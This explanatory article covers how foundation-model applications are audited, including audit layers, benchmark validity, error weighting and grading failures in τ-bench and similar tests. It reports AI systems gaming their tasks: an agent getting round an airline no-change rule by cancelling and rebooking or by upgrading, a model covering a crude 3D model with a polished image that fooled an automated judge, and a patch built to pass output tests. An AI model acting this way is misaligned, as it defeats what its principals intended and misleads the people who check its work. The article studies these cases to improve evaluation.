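# Auditing foundation-model applications: simulated tasks, compliance checks and real-world performance

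## What an application audit examines and what it is meant to show

In an audit of a foundation-model application, an examiner checks a product built on a general-purpose AI model against stated criteria. The examiner reports the findings to those who rely on them, such as a hospital choosing a triage assistant, an employer buying software that ranks applicants, or a regulator. They usually want to know how the product will perform once patients, applicants or customers use it, but an audit done before release gives only indirect evidence of this.

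*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates the study of AI auditing to 2014. At first, auditors dealt mostly with systems that had a single job, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. A foundation model, by contrast, is a large model trained on broad data that companies can adapt to many uses. GPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. One company trains and releases the model, and many others build applications on it. For instance, the accountancy firm Moore Kingston Smith built a tool for its own workflows on a foundation model, according to *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales.

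Suppose an airline puts a customer-service agent on its website. The foundation model writes the replies and selects the next action. The airline adds written instructions, including the fare rules; a database of bookings; tools for looking up, cancelling and rebooking flights; a chat window; and a way to reach a human employee. Changing any of these parts can change what a passenger gets, even if the model stays the same, so an auditor has to examine the whole application.

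### Audits, benchmarks, certificates and monitoring

Mökander and colleagues (2023) define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and weighing evidence about an entity's actions or properties and communicating the results to those concerned. The entity can be a system, an organisation or a process. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives a similar definition but adds that auditors typically check compliance with existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. The 2023 definition is wider because it covers both compliance audits, which need such a baseline, and risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what might go wrong.

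"Evaluation" is a broader term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. One tool for evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. The airline's engineers could run a benchmark on their agent every night without reporting the results to anyone. An auditor may use the same scores as evidence, but also has to decide whether they are relevant to the criteria and is accountable to an outsider for the conclusion.

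A certificate is a formal statement that a product or organisation conforms to a standard. An audit can provide the basis for one, but Mökander and colleagues distinguish the two because certification also requires a predefined standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, already holds a certificate under a standard named AIUC-1. According to Schellman, a firm that audits against this standard, the AIUC team first helps the company close gaps in its policies and technology, then tests the system with adversarial scenarios. An independent assessor then examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. The risks Schellman lists include hallucinations (invented facts), prompt injections (planted text that hijacks the agent), data leaks and unsafe use of tools. An agent could avoid all of these and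 still be poor at a task such as rebooking flights. At the ICAEW event, Franki Hackett of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton warned companies against treating their adherence to an information-security standard and their vendor's famous name as blanket assurance. Hackett said the important thing is how the organisation implements the model in its own environment.

In most AI audits, the auditor examines the system once or at intervals, whereas monitoring continues while the system is in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and the surrounding software and users change their habits. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as no longer valid when an assumption fails. Continuous monitoring has precedents in regulated sectors, and *Towards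 Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites finance, healthcare and pharmaceuticals. Monitoring yields evidence from real customers, but it can detect the agent's mistakes only after they have begun to affect those customers.

### Three layers of audit

When one company trains a model and another builds on it, an auditor can choose what to audit. Mökander and colleagues propose audits at three levels.

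A governance audit examines the organisation that develops the model. The auditor reviews its management structures and quality controls, documents how the model was developed, and maps who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The authors suggest testing at least its performance across many tasks, its robustness to unexpected inputs, its information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and its truthfulness. An application audit examines the finished product, such as the airline's agent.

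The authors argue that application audits are not enough on their own, even though harm occurs when people use products, because some faults, such as careless sourcing of training data, are easier to manage at the developer than in each downstream product. Model audits are not enough either. A high score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions across 38 domains, does not imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, and what counts as unjust discrimination varies with the setting and the jurisdiction. The authors therefore want application auditors to check whether the builder took account of the limits that model auditors found, and want their records of failures in use to go back to the developer. Brundage and colleagues, who write about developers, likewise hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model, and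 that high-risk settings need their own assessments.

Mökander and colleagues divide application audits into two components. One is the functionality audit, in which the auditor first checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and then whether it fits the model developer's intended uses and documented limits. Despite the name, this audit is mainly about the product's purpose rather than how well the product works. For the airline, an auditor would check the agent against consumer law and ask whether the company had overstated the agent's abilities.

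An impact audit examines how the agent's outputs affect different users, groups and the natural environment, regardless of the agent's purpose or design. An auditor might check, for example, whether passengers who write in broken English get fewer refunds. Auditors do part of this work before release, for instance in a sandbox, an artificial environment that imitates the real one, and the rest through monitoring after release. The authors compare this combination with the EU AI Act's conformity assessments and post-market monitoring plans. They concede that impact audits are hard to carry out because systems and their surroundings change each other over time, and indirect effects are difficult to trace to one cause.

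For application audits, the authors think it is typically sufficient to have black-box access, which lets the auditor submit inputs and observe outputs but not inspect the model. An auditor can learn how the agent's answers vary with the passenger's request just by sending requests and comparing answers. To check legal compliance, the auditor can often read what is already public, including the provider's claims and the user instructions. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) repeat the point in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* and add that auditors may in some cases need the input data as well. Others, including Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, dispute that black-box access is enough. The case for it is strongest for questions about outputs. When an impact audit covers what happened to passengers afterwards, the auditor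 needs the airline's records, which no degree of access to the model can replace.

### Completing tasks, meeting requirements, working in use

A report that an agent "passed" may mean that it completed the tasks, that it meets the requirements, or that it works in use, and each of these findings needs its own evidence. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents in commercial operation, describes separate checks. In simulation, a program tests whether the agent took the required steps, avoided prohibited actions and changed the records correctly. A second review of the same conversations covers every decision along the way, including the service quality and policy compliance of the replies, so a conversation with the right result can still count as a bad case. Versions that pass then serve part of the live traffic alongside the existing agent, and the developers compare the satisfaction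 of the customers each one served.

Some requirements depend on things outside the agent. A California law on customer-service chatbots forbids large private businesses from passing a chatbot off as a human. When a customer asks for a person, the business must, with some exceptions, make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment, according to CalMatters's digest of the bill. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the starting date as January 1. An airline whose agent completes every simulated task could still break this rule by employing too few people.

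A test of an airline agent shows how far the findings can diverge. In 2025 Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. In some runs the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In others it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. The simulated passenger got the new flight and every step complied with the wording of the policy, but the result was what the policy was meant to prevent. These runs counted as failures because the grading rules required the model to refuse.

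Anthropic then corrected several faults in the airline tasks and their grading, including this loophole, and the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Because the corrections were made together, the gain does not measure the effect of closing the loophole alone. The corrections also separated two models that had practically tied, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 70% on the original tasks but ended about ten points behind. Neither score could show whether the agent would have worked in use, because the test involved no real passengers, who might have been grateful, and no real airline, which might have lost money.

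Evidence from real use also needs careful reading. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because of a new voice bot. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank had told the union the technology was reducing call volumes for human workers. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* reports that weeks later the bank reversed the cuts and admitted it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant. The reversal shows that a favourable figure from live operation had not been enough to support the bank's decision, though it does not prove that the bot served callers badly.

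### Six premises between the result and performance in use

An airline's agent handles 90 of 100 simulated requests correctly, and the airline concludes that the agent will serve passengers well. Researchers can examine this inference using the argument-based account of validity from educational testing, which treats validity as a property of what people infer from a score, not of the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this account to machine learning. Under it, the evaluator states the intended inference and the conditions under which it holds, and then has to support those conditions. The airline's inference depends on six conditions.

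1. The measure captures good work. If a run counts as good when the booking ends in the right state, then the right end state must be most of what good service consists of. Specialists call this construct validity. The choice is open to argument. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which concerns a support agent for card deliveries, uses five criteria, among them failure to reissue a card, verification of the customer's input and concise replies. Someone who cared more about clear explanations would draw up a different list and might prefer a different agent.

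2. The grader is right. Whatever the measure, the rule, program, model or person that marks each run has to apply it correctly. A grader errs if it overlooks a refund that the agent did issue, or accepts a false statement because it sounds assured. The basic economy runs sit awkwardly between this premise and the one about the measure: perhaps the grader rejected a permitted solution, or perhaps nobody had properly specified what good work was.

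3. Simulated users act like real ones. The language model in the role of the passenger has to withhold information, misunderstand, insist and give up in roughly the way that passengers do. The likeness need not be complete. It has to hold wherever a difference would change how the agent performs.

4. The cases tested represent those to come. This concerns the mix of requests, however lifelike each conversation may be. A test made up of simple date changes tells the airline little about the night when a storm cancels two hundred flights.

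5. The system tested is the one deployed. "System" here means the model together with its instructions, tools, data and route to human staff. The company in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) put ten variants of one agent before its customers, including one built on GPT-4.1 and one on GPT-5. A result for one variant carries over to another only if the differences do not matter to the work.

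6. Better work leads to better outcomes. A process measure rates how the agent did its job, and an outcome measure records what happened to the people affected. The agent may do all that a good clerk would do while the passenger still misses the wedding, because no seats were left or because the passenger ignored the advice.

A weakness in one premise is not made good by strength in the others. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane to this effect: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". Reynolds adds a condition that is easier to overlook, namely that the links have to form a chain in the first place. Write C₁ and C₂ for two inferences that someone presents as consecutive, and Warr for "has enough support for the intended use". Then

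Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Good support for each of two inferences does not amount to support for the two in sequence. Suppose one study shows that the agent rebooks simulated passengers correctly, and another shows that passengers complain less when the airline's staff rebook them quickly. Even if both studies are sound, they do not establish that the agent will reduce complaints, because the second study was about staff. Reynolds recommends that evaluators compare the object studied, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period before joining two results. The risk of joining results wrongly is considerable in application audits, because the model's developer, the product's builder and the company that uses it each hold part of the evidence and none of them sees all of it.

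An airline can also avoid the chain of inference by measuring outcomes among live passengers. It then has little need of the simulation for that version of the agent in that period. A company that both runs the simulation and measures live outcomes can test whether one predicts the other. The developers of the card-delivery agent did this and found that variants with fewer failures offline tended to bring larger gains in customer satisfaction. That result supports using their test to choose between versions of this agent. It gives less reason to expect that the offline score would forecast how satisfied customers will be, or that another company's test would rank its agents equally well.

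## Choosing a measure of good work in a domain

Professions mostly describe good work in words. A triage nurse, for instance, should get urgent cases seen quickly without filling the clinic with people who could have stayed at home. To score a triage application, an auditor has to turn that description into a domain metric, a number for how well the application meets the field's standards. The auditor decides which quality to measure, which cases to test, who judges the answers and how much each kind of error counts. Reasonable people can disagree about all of these choices, and any one of them can change which application scores highest.

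### From a professional standard to a score

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 51 Kenyan doctors. To measure how well each advised front-line nurses, the researchers divided good advice into 11 domains, including agreement with medical guidelines, fit with local resources and omission of critical information. Raters scored each domain from 1 to 5.

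145 nurses wrote 7,606 vignettes (short written cases) from front-line practice. After the doctors rejected unsuitable vignettes and the researchers dropped those with poor or incomplete answers from the doctors, 5,107 remained. The researchers sampled 507 of these, taking up to 46 from each of twelve areas of care. This guarantees that neonatal care and gender-based violence appear in the test, but an average over the sample does not reflect the mix of patients at an ordinary clinic.

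Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience judged the answers in pairs, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. When two scores differed by one point, the lower one was used, and larger differences went to a consensus meeting. For errors, the physicians rated the likelihood and severity of harm on separate scales. The study reported the two averages separately, leaving readers to decide how to weigh rare but serious mistakes against common but minor ones.

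### Construct validity in a hard case

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. It is lower when something other than that quality affects the score, or when part of the quality does not affect the score.

The Kenyan results are hard to interpret because the scores may reflect how fully people write as well as what they know. On avoiding the omission of critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. The doctors may have known less, and more than half had less than a year of professional experience. But they also wrote their answers by hand at a workshop, typically in 10 to 15 minutes per vignette, and had not seen the rubric. The models were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines. A doctor may know that a feverish child needs a blood sugar test and still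 not write it down, perhaps because the nurse would do it anyway.

How much this matters depends on the claim. The ratings are fairly direct evidence about the written advice a nurse receives, because an omitted instruction doesn't reach the nurse, whatever the reason for the omission. They are weaker evidence about the doctors' clinical competence. An auditor could test the rival explanation by giving doctors more time and the models' instructions, or by asking them afterwards about each item they left out. If their scores rose sharply, the original gap was partly a difference in writing. The ratings are not direct evidence of what happens to patients, and the authors call for evaluation in real encounters.

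### Four definitions of success

Accuracy on an exam is the easiest measure to compute. A program compares the model's answers with a key and reports the share that match. If the key is right, nobody has to argue about the grading. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) report that language models do well on a variety of medical licensing exams. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts at once. Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues in which performance fell by up to 15% when models had to make diagnoses from a dataset of real patients.

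Having experts compare finished work is closer to how an employer would judge it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience built the tasks from their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the human professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 led in 2025 with 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties; stronger models have appeared since.

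Two human experts agreed on only 71% of these comparisons, so GDPval scores depend on judgements that another expert would often have made differently. Appearance also affects the scores. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, although it was among the models with the fewest accuracy errors. Prompting it to check its work, including the layout, raised its win rate by five percentage points. Better layout probably improves the quality of a slide deck, but a client might care much less about it in a memo on a tax liability.

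In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators count an AI's work as a success if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work did and a reasonable client would accept it. The index contains 240 projects, mostly past freelance jobs, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but switched to an overall verdict after finding that a design could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards.

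The best agent completed 2.5% of projects at the launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, while the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% and dates the rise to July 2026. The newer runs allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's drafts, so the gain comes from the whole system, not the model alone.

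Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95%, of them. Better evidence for trusting the human verdicts comes from the Center for AI Safety's attempt to replace them with an automated judge calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the difference. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a buyer choose between agents but not estimate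 how often a client would accept the work.

In open-source software, the counterpart to the client's verdict is the maintainers' decision whether to merge a patch, or accept a proposed change into the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that imitates this decision, built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion whose failure would stop a merge. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Tests, other programs and language models apply the criteria. Because patches that fail a blocker score zero and no patch can score above 100%, the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average score.

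In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to route every warning in a program through a new function. It sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, and the patch would pass an ordinary test of the program's output. It still failed a blocker, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. That verdict is right only if "good code" means code that other people can safely change later, rather than just code that works now.

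Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. New criteria reward thoroughness, for example by requiring the agent to fix the same bug in neighbouring code that the request did not mention. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. SWE-2 fell from third of eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, but the tasks and criteria changed together, so it is unclear which caused the fall.

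| Measure | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | The answer matches the key | Finding out the relevant facts |
| GDPval | An expert prefers the work to a professional's, or calls it a tie | Clarifying a vague request; dealing with other people |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work | Projects that need contact with the client |
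| FrontierCode 2.0 | The patch clears every blocker, then earns credit for quality | Revising the patch after a reviewer's comments |

One model can score very differently on these measures. GPT-5.2 won or tied in 71% of GDPval comparisons at its highest effort setting and completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. The gap is partly due to differences in the tasks, not just in how success is defined. GDPval tasks are shorter and mostly produce office documents, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of multimedia work, at which language models are weaker.

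The research organisation METR (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the definition, because it applied two definitions to the same patches. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues scored by automated tests, reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% acceptance would get 50%. Even then, the rates were about 24 percentage points below the test-based scores on average, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

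Some of the rejected patches had poor style, and some broke other code or did not properly fix the issue. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models may do better, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The agents also could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would, so METR's result applies to first attempts and is weak evidence of how much an agent could contribute with a reviewer's help.

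### Weighing errors

Suppose two applications each triage 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an emergency. Both handle 900 patients correctly, so both are 90% accurate. Application A sends 95 people to appointments they do not need and misses 5 emergencies. Application B sends 60 people to needless appointments and misses 40 emergencies. Write *n* for the number of needless appointments, *m* for the number of missed emergencies, and cₙ and cₘ for the harm done by one of each. The expected harm per patient is

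H = (n·cₙ + m·cₘ) / 1,000

If a needless appointment costs 1 and a missed emergency costs 50, A causes 0.345 units of harm per patient and B causes 2.06, about six times as much. Now suppose that a nurse phones every patient whom the application has told to stay at home, within minutes, so that a miss causes only a short delay. Suppose also that an appointment means a day's travel. With a cost of 2 for a needless appointment and 1 for a missed emergency, A causes 0.195 and B 0.160, so B is now the better choice. Subtracting one expression from the other shows where the order changes:

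H(B) − H(A) = 35 (cₘ − cₙ) / 1,000

B is better only when a missed emergency does less harm than a needless appointment. Few clinics are in that position, and most would choose A without having to work out exactly how much harm each error does.

The exact harm of each kind of error matters more when applications differ in accuracy. Application C sends 20 people to needless appointments and misses 8 emergencies, which makes it 97.2% accurate.

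| Application | Accuracy | Needless | Missed | Harm if cₙ = 1, cₘ = 50 | Harm if cₙ = 1, cₘ = 10 | Harm if cₙ = 2, cₘ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95 | 5 | 0.345 | 0.145 | 0.195 |
| B | 90% | 60 | 40 | 2.060 | 0.460 | 0.160 |
| C | 97.2% | 20 | 8 | 0.420 | 0.100 | 0.048 |

C does less harm than A if one missed emergency is less harmful than 25 needless appointments. If it is more harmful, A is safer despite its much lower accuracy. Two careful doctors could easily disagree about this comparison, and they couldn't tell from an accuracy figure that they need to discuss it.

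The choice of cases also affects the result. Suppose only 10 patients in 1,000 have an emergency, and each application keeps the same error rates for emergencies and non-emergencies. On average, A then produces about 105 needless appointments and misses 0.5 emergencies, while C produces 22 and misses 0.8. If a needless appointment counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 50, the expected harm per patient is about 0.13 for A and 0.06 for C. C is now the better choice, although the weights and the software are the same as before.

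A simple count of errors also ignores their size, which matters when some are far larger than others. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and collected 20 programs from it. Three did not run. Eight produced errors about as large as those of middle-ranked human entrants. Two had average errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome being studied. A right-or-wrong score would count those two the same as any other failure, but relying on them would have been far worse than having a program that did not run.

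Averaged ratings can conceal large errors as well. In the Kenyan study, if L is the likelihood that an answer does harm and S is how severe the harm would be, expected harm is the average of L × S over all the answers. That average is

E[LS] = E[L]·E[S] + Cov(L, S)

Separate averages for likelihood and severity give only the first term. If the answers most likely to do harm would also do the worst harm, the covariance is positive and expected harm is higher than the product of the two averages. Ratings from 1 to 5 are too rough for an exact calculation, but an auditor with the individual ratings could at least count the answers that scored badly on both.

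### Are benchmarks poor proxies for usefulness?

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) examine 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare, software and law, and argue that benchmark scores are often weak proxies for the human outcomes that matter. In some cases, people treated a convenient number as if it were the quality itself. In others, they mistook performance with AI help for lasting ability, or relied on an average that concealed failures for particular groups. One example is the company Epic's sepsis prediction system for hospitals, which missed 67% of cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients, despite strong results in internal validation.

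Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to measure utility instead, which they define as the change in what a person can do:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a list of indicators, such as the quality of a person's decisions or how much they remember later. "Before" can mean the person's ability before using the system, or their ability without it at the same point in time. The first comparison shows lasting change, and the second shows how much the system helps in the moment. The indicators are kept separate for each group of users because a combined score could hide harm to one group.

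Their cases show that scores can mislead in several ways, but not how often, because the cases are presented as examples of the gap. Some also involve older predictive systems, such as Epic's, rather than generative AI. In other examples, offline results did reflect real-world performance, as with the card-delivery agent whose offline failures tracked customer satisfaction. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness, mostly as help with isolated tasks, but would not infer from a high score on either that an AI could take over a whole job.

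Raman and colleagues reply that poor design is not the main problem. In their view a benchmark misleads when its users leave unstated the assumptions that connect it to real use. They separate task assumptions, which an evaluator can test by comparing conversations in the benchmark with conversations in use, from outcome assumptions, which require data on what people do afterwards. If R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in deployment and Γₐ is the contribution of assumption *a*, they write

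R_D − R_B ≈ Σ Γₐ

Raman and colleagues applied this to a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used chatbots to assess medical conditions. The models identified 95% of the conditions when given complete descriptions by doctors, 83% when given single messages written by users, and 64% in conversations of several turns. The people who used the chatbots identified only 34%. Raman and colleagues therefore attribute 12 points of the 61-point gap to who wrote the query, 19 to the multi-turn conversation and the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions, above all that people would adopt the model's answer.

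However, the 30 points are a remainder, so they would include any other difference between the test and the trial. The split between the first two also depends on the order in which the authors relaxed the assumptions, as they acknowledge, and the numbers come from one trial. Still, the exercise makes the complaint about benchmarks more useful because it helps identify what an evaluator can fix. Better test conversations might account for about half of this gap. To account for the rest, someone has to observe people making decisions, which is close to what Mondal and Bhardwaj ask for. The two papers differ more on whether to keep the benchmark as a first stage than on what evidence an auditor needs.

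Raman and colleagues are probably too generous to benchmarks outside medicine. They contrast healthcare with coding, where they say evaluations represent deployment because developers can reproduce the work in a sandbox. But maintainers in METR's study rejected about half (after adjustment) of the patches that passed the tests, even though the tests ran on real code. The unstated assumption was that maintainers want any patch that passes.

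Raman and colleagues propose a BenchmarkCard to make such assumptions explicit. A benchmark's designers fill in this short form once, and a prospective user then checks it against the intended setting. Their example for the chatbot trial covers who wrote the cases, whether the information is complete, whether there is more than one turn, who makes the final decision and what outcome the designers measure. They have not yet tested whether such cards improve decisions. The example also has no entry for how serious different errors are. A clinic choosing between applications A and C would need one that states how many needless appointments it would accept to avoid one missed emergency and how common emergencies are among its patients.

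## How a simulated task run works and where its grading fails

In a simulated task run, an application does a job in an artificial environment with made-up records and tools, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. Sierra's *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used environment for customer service, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Developers still report scores on its successors, including τ²-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 found ways around the basic economy rule.

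### One retail task from start to finish

In one retail task, a language model plays a customer called Mei Davis. Before the run, it receives instructions that the agent never sees. Mei wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and must mention both requests together. If the shop can grant only one, Mei prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instructions add that Mei is in debt and sad today, "but very brief".

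The agent works from a policy document. Under this policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent has to discover that Mei's two requests conflict. The agent must also get the customer's confirmation before changing an order.

The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach it only through tools, which are short Python functions. Seven tools change records and eight do not. The same call on the same records always has the same effect. Some tools enforce rules, for instance by returning an error if the payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy document. In the airline version, for example, the agent has to work out how many bags a passenger must pay for, and the booking tool accepts a wrong number.

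A good run might begin with Mei asking for the return and the exchanges. The agent looks up the order and the prices of the cheaper versions, and explains that it can do only one of the two requests. It says the return would save $54.04 and the exchanges $41.64. Mei chooses the return and confirms it, and the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and Mei's credit card. The simulated customer reads the agent's messages but never sees the tool calls. When it has nothing more to ask, it produces a stop marker, which ends the run.

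A program then makes two checks. It compares the final database with the one that the correct return would have produced. The agent may have searched the records in any order, but a missing, wrong or extra change fails the run. The program also searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Each check yields 1 or 0, and the reward for the run is their product:

r = r_action × r_output

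An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions $41.64 gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. The main score is the average reward over all tasks.

This grading is fast and repeatable, and an agent can't improve its score by sounding confident. But it works only if each task has exactly one correct final state. To achieve this, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation and revised the wording until they saw no more ambiguity. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those that the agent rarely or never passed. They acknowledged that a reward of 1 may still not mean the agent succeeded. For example, an agent could break the policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, and still pass.

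### Later versions and current scores

In 2024, an agent built on GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks and 35% of its airline tasks. τ²-bench added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk the customer through steps it cannot take itself. Its lead author, Victor Barres, dates τ²-bench to June 2025 and τ³-bench to March 2026.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds banking and voice tasks. In the banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and often learns that a tool exists only by reading them. At launch, GPT-5.2 passed about 25% of these tasks, and only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, so finding them was just part of the difficulty. The voice tasks add accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents passed 26–38% of tasks with these additions and 31–51% with clean audio,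 while text agents with reasoning reached about 85%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* lists the same two conditions for passing a call as in the text version: the right final database and the required information. The 2026 release also includes more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks, according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training that used it.

Current models score near the maximum on the older tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on the English tasks and on a Japanese version. In English, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 87% of airline, 81% of retail and 85% of telecom tasks, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B passed 87%, 89% and 99%. In Japanese, Claude Fable 5 passed 91%, 85% and 99%. OpenRouter passes requests on to firms that host models, and its *τ²-Bench* page explains that it now uses the airline tasks to compare these hosts,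 not the models.

### When success is not a database state

A psychiatric consultation has no single correct final state. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates a clinic using 1,193 anonymised patient records. One language model plays a patient with symptoms and memories taken from one of the records. The model under test plays the doctor, who interviews the patient, requests examinations, writes a clinical note, makes a diagnosis and proposes a treatment.

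The researchers graded part of this work against the record, checking, for example, whether the interview brought out the documented symptoms and whether the diagnosis matched. Human experts averaged about 87% across five such measures. GPT-5.5 averaged about 52%, the highest of the eleven models listed alongside them. Nearly two-fifths of the gap between the experts and GPT-5.5 comes from one measure, the share of the recorded examinations that the doctor requested, which was 92% for the experts and 23% for GPT-5.5.

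For medical examinations, a patient record is a less reliable answer key than the shop's database. It records only what one hospital did, so a doctor who requests another reasonable test is told "result unavailable" and gets no credit. The experts' high score suggests that psychiatrists largely agree on which tests to order, but some of these tests may be hospital routine that a model could not infer from the conversation.

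A program can't grade other qualities, such as empathy and diagnostic rigour, by comparing records. Yang and colleagues rated them from 1 to 5. General-purpose language models gave the same score as specialists only 22.5% of the time, so the researchers trained five smaller models, one for each quality, partly on clinicians' choices between candidate ratings. These raters scored 0.944 on a measure of agreement with specialists where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.677 for the general-purpose models. Their ratings can still be hard to interpret. The human experts averaged 1.22 for empathy, below all eleven models tested. Psychiatrists may type curtly to a simulated patient, but the raters may also be rewarding warm phrases that language models produce by habit.

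τ-bench specifies the expected final database state for every task, so researchers can use it to check how well a language model grades conversations. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a model judge 2,160 airline and retail runs from their transcripts. Companies often grade live conversations this way because they have no record of the correct outcome for each one. When the model judged the same run twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of runs.

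Human annotators confirmed 11 runs in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even when it was given the policy document. A stronger model passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the runs in which the agent had acted correctly.

A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed anything in a task that called for no change. But the program needs part of the answer key, so a company could use it on live conversations only if it already knew which requests the agent should grant. The program would also pass an agent that booked the wrong flight, because it checks only whether a change occurred.

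### Passing without the ability

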